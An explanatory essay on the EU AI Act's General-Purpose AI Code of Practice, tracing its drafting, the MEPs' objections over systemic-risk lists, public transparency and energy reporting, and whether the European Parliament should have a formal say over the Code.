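# Should the European Parliament have a formal say over the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI?

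## How the Code is written and approved, and what Parliament can do

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member-state governments sit, adopted it together in 2024. One chapter sets out in broad terms the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. Most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary text that independent experts drafted under the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI models. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025.

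Parliament helped to write the AI Act, but it cannot vote on the Code or veto it, and it has no right to be consulted. Whether it should have one of these powers came under debate in 2025, when members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who had negotiated the Act protested that drafts of the Code narrowed the Act's requirements. The answer depends largely on how much legal weight a voluntary text can carry.

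### What the law demands and what signing changes

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a GPAI model. According to the summary in the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), a provider must keep technical documentation up to date and hand it to the authorities on request, give certain information to companies that build on its model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties.

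Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks that the most capable models pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave), assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. These two articles don't specify how many tests to run or exactly which risks to test for, so the Code provides that detail.

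Providers do not have to sign the Code. Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and providers that follow them are legally presumed to comply. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 53* page, "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Act thus treats the Code as a stopgap, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for GPAI models, according to the latest update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

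Signing also changes how the European Commission supervises a provider. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised signatories that its enforcement would focus on whether they keep to the Code. In its questions and answers on the Code, it also promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Fines became possible on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

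The Commission maintains that the Code adds nothing to the Act's obligations. The MEPs worried that the Code might instead leave out something the Act requires. The duty would still be legally binding, but the authority that should enforce it mainly checks signatories against the Code, which wouldn't mention it.

Most of the large providers have signed. Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and is not on the list.

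### Article 56, step by step

Article 56 governs how a code comes about. The page artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* reproduces the wording adopted in 2024, which was in force throughout the disputes of 2025. Under that wording the procedure runs as follows:

1. The AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting. Together with the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives that advises on how the Act is applied, it must aim to ensure that the code covers at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including the type and nature of the systemic risks.
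2. The AI Office may invite all GPAI providers and the relevant national authorities to take part. Civil society organisations, industry, academics and other stakeholders "may support the process".
3. The AI Office and the AI Board assess whether the code covers the obligations in the two articles, and publish their assessment of its adequacy.
4. The Commission may approve the code by an implementing act, which gives it "general validity within the Union".
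5. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself, again by implementing act.

Parliament has no role in any of these steps. The Council is not named in them either, but its member governments have seats on the Board and on the committee that controls implementing acts. So although Parliament and the Council made the law together, only the Council's members have a part in these steps. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since changed the third step.

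The difference between delegated and implementing acts matters for any proposal to involve Parliament. With a delegated act, the Commission supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law, and either Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting within a set period. For example, the Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations only by a delegated act, which Parliament could block. With an implementing act, the Commission settles how a law is to apply, under the control of a committee of member-state experts. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) explain in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for Parliament's research service, that these experts can reject a draft by qualified majority. Parliament can only object that a draft exceeds the powers the law confers. The Commission must then review the draft, but may still adopt it.

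### The drafting, from July 2024 to August 2025

The AI Office opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the opening session on 30 September. They divided into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on different aspects of systemic risk. Thirteen independent experts selected by the AI Office led the groups as chairs and vice-chairs and wrote the text. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake among the chairs.

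In each round, the chairs published a draft, participants commented on it in online meetings or in writing, and the chairs rewrote it. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs because the Code was addressed to them. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. By the Commission's final count, more than 1,400 participants had sent in over 1,600 written submissions and there had been 40 workshops. Participants could comment as much as they liked, but they did not vote. The chairs decided what went into the text, with the AI Office's support.

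The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. The chairs missed that date by almost ten weeks, and the text of 10 July contained some late changes that MEPs complained about. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, with 12 commitments in all. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, recommending it to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders". She was basing the code's legitimacy on the people who took part, not on the involvement of elected representatives.

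On 17 July, the AI Office invited companies to sign the Code, before anyone had formally judged it adequate. The Commission gave its judgement on 1 August, one day before the obligations for GPAI models began to apply. It concluded that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, according to the summary in CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. It acknowledged that the Code has no formal key performance indicators, which Article 56 calls for "as appropriate", but considered the reporting commitments sufficient for now. The AI Board also assessed the Code positively.

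Three weeks is a short time for such a review. The review also had a structural problem, because the AI Office had chosen the people who drafted the text and overseen their work. The only outside check was the Board, which consists of government representatives.

Article 53 refers to an "approved" code of practice, but Article 56 uses the verb "approve" only for the Commission's implementing act. The Commission has nevertheless treated the adequacy assessment as enough. In its questions and answers, it ties the benefits of signing to a code "assessed as adequate by the AI Office and the Board", and its page on the Code, as of September 2026, mentions no implementing act. This reading is workable and got the Code into use on time. But it also meant that the Code took effect without going before the committee of member states, and that Parliament had no draft implementing act to which it could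 raise even its weak objection.

The procedure will matter again because the AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years. The Office already chairs a taskforce in which the signatories discuss how to apply the Code.

### What Parliament can do without a formal say

Parliament can influence the Code only through non-binding means. MEPs can put written questions to the Commission, which must answer them under the EU treaties. Committees can invite officials and experts to hearings. MEPs can also write letters, as they did when they first intervened over the Code.

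In July 2024, before the drafting began, a group of MEPs wrote a letter protesting at what they understood to be the Commission's plan to involve only model providers at the start. One of them was Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had been one of the two rapporteurs leading Parliament's work on the Act. The MEPs warned that companies might "define concrete practices on their own terms", as quoted in ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), and asked for a process that included civil society and academics.

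On 11 July, *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, had promised an open call in reply to a letter from concerned lawmakers, evidently this one. The call, published on 30 July, invited civil society and academics, as the MEPs had asked. It is hard to know how much they influenced this. Bertuzzi understood that the call might be launched as early as the following week, so the AI Office was probably already preparing it. The request was also easy to grant, because it concerned who could take part and not what the Code would contain.

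Parliament's more regular channel is a working group on the implementation of the Act, run jointly by its committees on the internal market and on civil liberties. Kroet (2024), in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*, reported that the group would be co-chaired by Benifei and McNamara, an Irish liberal who had entered Parliament that summer. Parliament already had similar groups for its laws on digital services and digital markets. As Kroet (2024) described in *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group*, members of these groups follow how the Commission carries out a law, scrutinise delegated acts, and invite officials and companies to discuss new developments. Most of their meetings are private. The AI group's co-chairs report back to committee in public, and the European Parliament lists such reports from the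 first meeting of October 2024 to February 2026.

The group had access to the drafters. The chairs and vice-chairs presented their work to it on 11 December 2024, and they counted meetings with Parliament among the inputs to their third draft. The Commission also planned to discuss its template for the training data summary with Parliament before adopting it. But member states had more access. As of March 2025, the timeline on the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed four sessions with the AI Board or its subgroup between December and March, and one with Parliament.

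All of this depended on goodwill. Stieffatre's *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources* reports that in January 2025 Benifei complained to the internal market committee about other texts under the Act, the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices and on the definition of an AI system. He said the drafting was not transparent and the latest version was not available. MEPs could at least read each draft of the Code and question its authors, but they had no legal right to do either.

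On 12 December 2024, the day after the chairs' visit, Benifei told the committee that some measures in the Code's first draft needed to be clearer and stronger. He wanted providers to share enough information for others to assess whether a model is biased and whether it complies with data protection law. According to Stieffatre, in *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*, the group also found the method for defining systemic risk unclear, and asked for the second draft to require providers to have an independent expert assess their systemic risks and the steps taken against them. The second draft was due a week later, so the chairs had little time to act on these detailed requests.

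On 17 February 2025 Benifei reported again, on the second draft. Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* records that he still had "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data and about how much access companies that build on a model would have to the information. By then MEPs were judging the draft against the requirements of the Act. The third draft came out three weeks later, and Benifei (2025) and other negotiators of the Act wrote to Virkkunen with their objections.

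## The March 2025 letter on the third draft

Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act sent the letter to Virkkunen on 25 March 2025, two weeks after the third draft came out. Five were sitting MEPs from four political groups, ranging from the centre-right to the Greens: Benifei, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn, Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky. Deirdre Clune and Petar Vitanov had since left Parliament. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had led the negotiations for the Council under the Spanish presidency. She no longer held that post and did not speak for the Council, but her signature meant that the complaint came from negotiators for both institutions. The signatories wrote as people who knew what the deal meant, and McNamara, who had entered Parliament after the negotiations, did not sign.

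### Two lists of risks

They objected to how the draft classified the risks that providers of the most capable models have to look for. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, traces the change. The first two drafts treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The first also named large-scale disinformation, and the second named large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, that endangers fundamental rights or democratic values.

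The third draft divided the risks into two lists. Every provider of a model with systemic risk had to assess the four risks on the first list: large-scale cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The second list, headed "for potential consideration", covered risks to public health, safety and public security; to fundamental rights such as free expression, privacy and non-discrimination; and to society as a whole, including democratic processes.

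In a note on their changes, Oliver and colleagues described the risks on the other list as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The measure itself was stricter. If a provider could reasonably foresee that its model would pose another systemic risk, it "shall" select that risk too, provided the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

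So the signatories' claim that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was now "entirely voluntary" matched the chairs' note but overstated how much freedom the measure gave providers. Their worry was still reasonable, because a provider that wanted to do less could have cited the note. Any additional risk a provider did select would also get lighter treatment, since providers had to define risk tiers in advance, including one they would consider unacceptable, only for the four risks on the mandatory list.

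In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a digital rights organisation, civil society groups wrote that outside assessors would examine only the risks that the provider had identified. They added that providers could withhold from European companies building on their models any information about risks the providers had not selected.

### What the Act says about systemic risk

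The signatories relied mainly on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which names fundamental rights and society as a whole alongside health, safety and security. They also cited recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, whose examples of systemic risks include negative effects on democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and disinformation. They added Article 1, under which the Act's purpose includes protecting fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. In their view, providers could not treat risks to fundamental rights and society as optional, because the legislature had written them into the definition.

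They also accused the drafters of confusing which models fall under the stricter rules with which risks the providers of those models must assess. Capabilities help determine which models are covered, through the computing threshold, although the Commission can also designate models below it using criteria that include their reach. The signatories argued that once a model is covered, its provider must assess all the systemic risks it may pose, without a further test of how significant each one is. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the largest platforms must assess systemic risks once designated.

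CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) contains a similar objection. CDT argued that, by tying each risk to high-impact capabilities, the draft would exclude harms to fundamental rights that do not come from a model's technical lead over others. For example, a provider could say that discrimination is not specific to its most advanced capabilities, because weaker models discriminate too.

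But the Act's wording supports the drafters here. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) begins with "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. The signatories left out this phrase when they quoted the definition. They can answer that recital 110 lists bias and discrimination among the systemic risks, so the legislature must have thought that such harms could qualify. But although a recital helps to interpret an article, it cannot remove one of the article's conditions.

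The signatories were right that the Act doesn't let providers treat fundamental rights as an optional category. Their broader claim, that no further narrowing is allowed once a model has been designated, is harder to reconcile with the definition.

### Can a voluntary code break the rule on essential matters?

The signatories added a constitutional argument in a footnote. Under EU law, only the legislature may adopt the essential rules on a subject, and it cannot delegate them. If the Code rewrote the definition of systemic risk, its drafters would be taking a decision that belongs to Parliament and the Council. The footnote quotes paragraph 64 of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012) in Case C-355/10, Parliament v Council.

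That case was about border patrols at sea. In 2010 the Council adopted a decision setting rules for operations coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency, using a power to supplement "non-essential" parts of the Schengen Borders Code. The rules allowed border guards to stop, board, search and seize ships, and to take those aboard to another country. A separate part, which the Council labelled non-binding, contained guidelines on rescue and on where to land the people rescued. Parliament could have blocked the decision under the procedure then in force, but instead asked the Court to annul it afterwards.

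The Court annulled the whole decision but left the rules in effect until new ones replaced them. It reasoned that such powers require political choices that weigh conflicting interests, and that they can interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature must be involved. The annulment covered the guidelines despite their "non-binding" label, because they formed part of the plan for each operation and the participants had to comply with that plan.

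The letter signatories' best argument from this case is that the Court looked at what a text does and disregarded its label. Deciding whether the largest AI companies must test for discrimination or election interference is a political choice about fundamental rights, which the legislature had arguably already made. The Commission appointed the chairs, would judge their text, and would supervise the companies that signed it mainly by checking whether they kept to it. The text would therefore influence how the law works even though it is called voluntary.

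The best reply is that the Court found the Frontex guidelines to be binding in fact, whereas a provider can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta later did. Soon after the ruling, in *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (2012), the legal service of the Council of the European Union rejected the idea that measures without binding force could count as essential elements of a law. The Council had just lost the case and had an interest in reading the ruling narrowly, but that reading fits the Court's reasoning.

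The Council had adopted the border rules itself, whereas outside experts wrote the Code. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission announced that it had "received" the final version. An action for annulment requires an EU institution or body to have adopted an act meant to have legal effects. In March 2025 the Code was still a draft, and its preamble stated that gaps in the Code did not release providers from their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

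As the law stands, the reply is stronger. The case would matter much more if the Commission approved a code by implementing act, because it would then be enacting the code. An implementing act that removed fundamental rights from the definition of systemic risk would be an obvious target for a lawsuit. The published assessment that a code is adequate falls somewhere in between. The AI Office and the Board make that assessment themselves, and it allows providers to rely on the code but does not oblige them to follow it.

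The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that Parliament had not lost its right to sue by failing to use its veto. Parliament can therefore challenge a binding act in court whether or not it had a say beforehand. But it has no way to challenge a non-binding text that changes how the Commission enforces the law.

### What the signatories asked for

The signatories asked Virkkunen to ensure a "clear, concrete and strong Code of Practice" that would protect society against risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and to reject, if necessary, any code that would not. The Act already allowed for a rejection. This would not have handed the decision to Parliament, because the Commission could then have written common rules itself.

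They called the reinterpretation of the Act "undemocratic", but they did not ask for Parliament to have a vote, a veto or a right of consultation. No MEP appears to have asked publicly for any of these that spring. In social media comments quoted in DutchNews.nl's *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*, Van Sparrentak addressed the substance of the draft, saying that providers must assess these risks "without a complex maze of additional narrowing criteria".

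Benifei made the same argument when Parliament's internal market committee debated the Code on 28 April. Szczepanski (2025) reported for the news site Electron Libre that he feared the Commission was making developers' obligations lighter than those in the Act, and that he called on it to revise the Code substantially before publication. By then his criticism also covered transparency and copyright. He was still asking the Commission to correct the text rather than to let Parliament decide on it.

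### The replies from the Commission and the chairs

A Commission spokesperson told Meyer that the Commission would respond to the letter in due course and that, on whether to approve the Code, it "reserves its position at this stage pending the final draft". The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) had already presented the text as a work in progress by independent experts. This was accurate, and it meant that the Commission did not have to defend the two lists as its own.

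The AI Office was more forthcoming in private. Benifei and other former negotiators met its staff on the day they sent the letter, and he came away optimistic. "I think the issues we raised have been considered", he told Meyer. He also suspected that US pressure had contributed to the weaker draft, and said it would be naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. Schaake, one of the chairs, spoke approvingly of the signatories' comments on the law's scope and welcomed their suggestions for the wording.

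The chairs had explained the two lists in the draft itself. They had narrowed the mandatory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They wrote that some of the risks they had left off were serious, but that other parts of the Act, or other laws such as the EU's data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act, dealt with them better. Because so much was uncertain, they also wanted to avoid fixing too small a set of risks and to leave room for providers to assess more in future.

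Article 3(65) supports the point about capabilities, but the point about other laws is weaker. The data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act were already law when Parliament and the Council negotiated the AI Act, and they still included fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk. Overlap may be a good reason to avoid duplicating work, but it doesn't show that the legislature meant to leave fundamental rights to those other laws.

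Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, went further than the MEPs and left the drafting process on 2 April. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, complained that the Code contained no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to access to reliable information (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). The organisation also objected to industry's influence on the process. Its departure drew attention to these complaints but did not affect the procedure, because participants had no vote.

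### What changed in the final Code

The final text of July gave the letter's signatories some of what they wanted. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) dropped the heading "for potential consideration" and rewrote the procedure for identifying risks.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
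| Risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same four |
| Fundamental rights and society as a whole | On a separate list "for potential consideration" | Two of the five types of risk from which providers must compile a list |
| When a provider must consider a further risk | When it can reasonably foresee that the model will pose the risk | When the risk could stem from the model and be systemic |
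| Link to high-impact capabilities | Required | Still required |
| Description of harmful manipulation | Does not mention democratic processes | Mentions harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights |

Under the new procedure, a provider compiles a list of possible risks based on all five types, analyses their characteristics, and identifies those that are systemic. The provider must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. The chairs also added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise writes in its summary that providers are expected to identify risks beyond the four fixed ones, including risks to fundamental rights.

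Van Sparrentak's complaint about narrowing criteria was partly addressed. The third draft had listed a harm's speed, the difficulty of reversing it and its link to advanced capabilities, without ranking them. Samwald and colleagues made only three characteristics essential, all taken from Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the value chain. Speed and irreversibility became contributing characteristics, as did a model's reach, which the signatories had stressed.

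The letter probably influenced these changes, but it is hard to say how much. The changes closely match the MEPs' main complaint, and the MEPs had direct access to the AI Office and a sympathetic hearing from at least one chair. But CDT had published its criticism a week before the letter, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also objected that the draft narrowed the range of risks. The chairs were also collecting comments from all participants until 30 March.

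The letter's signatories did not get fundamental rights or democracy added to the four risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess. A provider must now consider, for example, whether its model could cause large-scale discrimination, but it can leave discrimination out of the full assessment if it concludes that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

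## The final text of July 2025 and the complaint about energy data

In the last round of drafting, the MEPs gained some ground on the risk lists but lost some elsewhere. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs had said they would use stakeholders' feedback to improve the text. They then worked for almost four months without publishing another full draft. On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, participants heard about the main changes at a closing online session.

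### Public transparency

The change that drew the most protest concerned what companies tell the public. Under the Code, a provider of a model with systemic risk sends the AI Office a framework explaining how it manages such risks in general, and a report on each model. The third draft also committed providers to publish information about systemic risks where this was necessary to assess and mitigate them. At the session on 3 July, participants learned that the provisions on public transparency would be removed because they had no legal basis in the Act.

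Six organisations and four individuals objected the next day in an open letter to Virkkunen, other Commission officials and the chairs. The European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces the letter. The signatories, who included the AI safety groups SaferAI and The Future Society, asked for the wording of the second or third draft to be restored. They argued that publication would add little to companies' burden, because they already had to write the documents for the AI Office. They also argued that people exposed to a risk without their consent could then find flaws in a company's reasoning and prepare defences. At the least, they wrote, companies should release the documents on request.

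Their legal case was weaker. They cited Article 95, but it deals with codes of conduct for AI systems, a different instrument from the Code of Practice. They also cited Article 56, under which a code should cover the documentation of risk management, but that article doesn't mention publishing the documentation. When Parliament and the Council wanted companies to publish something, they wrote that requirement into the Act, as they did with the summary of training content.

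So the Act probably doesn't oblige companies to publish their frameworks and reports. But Article 56 requires a code to cover "at least" the Act's obligations, and signing is voluntary. The chairs could therefore have included publication in the code, even without a legal basis for forcing it on companies.

The safety and security chapter published on 10 July kept a reduced measure on public transparency. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would undermine their safeguards, and they need not publish a summary for a model at least as safe as one they have already assessed. The protests may have helped to save this measure, although the session took place only a week before publication. The provider makes the first judgement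 on whether publication is necessary, which gives companies room to publish little.

### Other changes to the commitments

The third draft had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final chapter has ten. The chairs merged most of the missing ones into others. For example, the third draft had a separate commitment to obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk. The final chapter covers outside evaluators mainly in an appendix on testing models. It still requires them, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The commitment not to retaliate against workers who report risks became part of a measure on companies' risk culture.

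The final text also dropped a measure from the copyright chapter. Under the third draft, a provider that acquired data collected by someone else would have made reasonable efforts to find out whether the collector's web crawlers had followed website owners' instructions. Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures in the final Code, five of them on copyright.

The late changes made the procedure for identifying risks stricter than the one the MEPs had attacked in March. But the final text also gave less prominence to outside assessment and public summaries, which let people other than the company and the AI Office check the work.

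### The MEPs' questions

By 9 July a cross-party group of MEPs had sent the Commission a series of written questions. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) quotes their complaint about "the last-minute removal of key areas of the code of practice", including public transparency, and about weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risks. The group included McNamara and four signatories of the March letter: Benifei, Voss, Lagodinsky and Van Sparrentak.

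The MEPs also complained about the procedure. In a passage quoted by IAPP, they asked how the Commission could consider due process safeguarded "if the European Parliament was not consulted on such significant changes", while most providers had reportedly received the full text. In March the negotiators had objected only to the draft's content. Now MEPs treated consultation of Parliament as part of due process, which was the closest they had come to claiming a formal say, although Article 56 gives Parliament no right to be consulted.

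If the report about providers was accurate, the complaint was fair. The Commission had a practical reason to show the text to the companies that would have to sign it, but that was no reason to keep it from the MEPs monitoring the Act. A right of consultation would have given those MEPs the text before publication and time to comment, but it would not have obliged the chairs to restore anything.

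Written questions were a poor tool for this purpose. Parliament's rules give the Commission six weeks to answer an ordinary question and three weeks for a priority one. The Commission published the Code the day after Bertuzzi's report, well before any answer would have been due.

### Why the co-chairs welcomed the Code

A week later, on 16 July, Benifei and McNamara welcomed the Code as co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act. They called it a "compromise that retains core protections" despite intense lobbying, time pressure and geopolitical tensions, according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* adds that they considered it timely and practical.

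They supported the Code as a necessary first layer of protection but worried about how it would work in practice, Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports. Benifei had already set out his conditions in a statement to IAPP. He wanted the AI Office to supervise companies robustly, impose real consequences for non-compliance and keep talking to civil society. He said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had also won concessions, "so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code".

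This was less of a reversal than it looks, because the MEPs' questions concerned what had been lost late in the drafting, whereas the co-chairs were judging the whole Code, including what they had gained since March. Once the Commission had published the text, further attacks on it could also have helped companies that did not want to sign. Businesses were pressing the Commission to delay the Act itself, so for MEPs who wanted the obligations to apply on time, an imperfect code was probably better than none.

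The two co-chairs did not speak for everyone who had protested. When Voss posted the questions on LinkedIn, he wrote that the group still felt the Code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty. The European Parliament published the co-chairs' statement as the reaction of "lead MEPs", and Parliament as a whole did not vote on the Code.

By contrast, Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, told IAPP that the Code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act. He acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety and security measures, but said the provisions on copyright complaints and on opting out of training had become worse. He also wanted more time for companies to comply. Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council was more cautious, saying that companies would have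 to decide whether the Code was workable and that they needed clear guidelines from the Commission.

We cannot judge from these objections whether the chairs struck the right balance, because a text can draw complaints from both sides and still omit something the law requires. The dispute over energy data was about such an omission.

### Energy consumption in the Act and in the Code

Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation that Article 53 requires, including the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used, according to the *Energy and resource efficiency* page of the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

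This rule was already a compromise: Parliament and the Council had allowed estimates because energy use was so hard to measure. Irina Orssich, a Commission official responsible for AI policy, said in November 2024 that energy use had come up in the negotiations on the Act but "it was hardly possible to measure it". According to Kroet, she also said that the Commission was still looking for benchmarks.

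The Code contains a form on which providers record the information that Annex XI requires. According to the Green Software Foundation, a non-profit that promotes low-carbon software, the form covers energy consumption, but providers are exempt from reporting it if they lack "critical information from compute or hardware provider". A practical reason for such an exemption is that many AI developers rent chips in other companies' data centres, so they never see the electricity bill and may not know how much power the cooling takes.

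But Annex XI already covers that situation, because it requires no more than an estimate. A provider has to document the computing used for training anyway, and it can convert this into a rough energy figure. For example, a model might be trained with 10²⁵ operations, the Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. That takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, training uses about 10 gigawatt-hours. If the provider knows only that the draw is between 1 and 2 kilowatts, the estimate ranges from about 7 to 14 gigawatt-hours.

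The Code therefore excuses providers from giving a figure when the Act still requires one. This makes the energy complaint legally stronger than the March letter's broader claims, which conflicted with the wording of the definition of systemic risk.

Article 53 of the Act also lets the Commission set measurement and calculation methods by delegated act, particularly for the items on computing and energy, and amend Annex XI the same way. Parliament could therefore have blocked an exemption for missing data if the Commission had written it into the annex, but the drafters put the exemption in a voluntary form, over which Parliament had no such power.

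### Lagodinsky's complaint

Lagodinsky, a German Green who had followed the Act throughout the negotiations, wrote to Virkkunen on 29 July 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, reports that Lagodinsky called the exemption a last-minute loophole that defied the legal text, and urged the Commission to fix it when assessing the Code's adequacy. Three days later the Commission judged the Code adequate, and the exemption remained.

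In October he complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. He argued that the exemption violated the Act and made its transparency obligations unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). "Unenforceable" is too strong, because the legal duty remains and the AI Office can still demand the information from a provider. But the Commission mainly checks signatories against the Code, and a signatory that uses the exemption still complies with the Code.

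The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, recorded as case 3162/2025/MIK in Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that she asked the Commission to address the specific concerns about energy reporting, to clarify why it believed it had no power to assess individual elements of the Code, and to explain how it would decide whether to approve the Code by implementing act. She requested a first meeting by 20 March.

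### Can the Commission judge only the whole Code?

Lagodinsky had suggested that the Commission amend the Code to bring it into line with the Act. The Commission replied that its role was only to decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate.

The Commission has a point about amendments. Article 56 gives it no power to rewrite a code, and the Code would no longer be the independent experts' work if officials could change lines after the experts had finished. Companies would also be less willing to sign a text the Commission could change on its own.

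The AI Office and the Board probably had to assess individual elements of the Code, because judging whether it covered the Act's obligations meant comparing it with each one. The Commission did comment on one element in its assessment, noting that the Code had no formal key performance indicators. It could have noted the problem with energy data in the same way and reminded signatories that they still had to provide an estimate. Under the Act, the AI Office must also encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes, so it can seek a correction without writing one itself.

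If the Commission can only accept or reject the whole Code, small conflicts with the Act are likely to survive. Rejecting the Code over one entry on a form, a few days before the obligations began to apply, would have been disproportionate. A parliamentary vote on the finished text would have given MEPs the same choice.

### The request for an implementing act

Lagodinsky also suggested that the Commission approve the Code by implementing act, so that it would apply uniformly across the EU. This was an odd suggestion from an MEP, because it would have given member states a vote in committee and Parliament only its weak right to object. As the Act then stood, the committee could have blocked the draft by a qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

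The request makes more sense as a way to hold the Commission responsible. Parliament or a member state could have challenged an implementing act in the EU courts if it conflicted with Annex XI, so the Commission would have had a strong reason to remove the exemption first. But if the Commission had approved the Code unchanged, it would have given the exemption "general validity" across the EU, and Lagodinsky's original complaint would have been harder to resolve without going to court.

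### What the Ombudsman can and cannot compel

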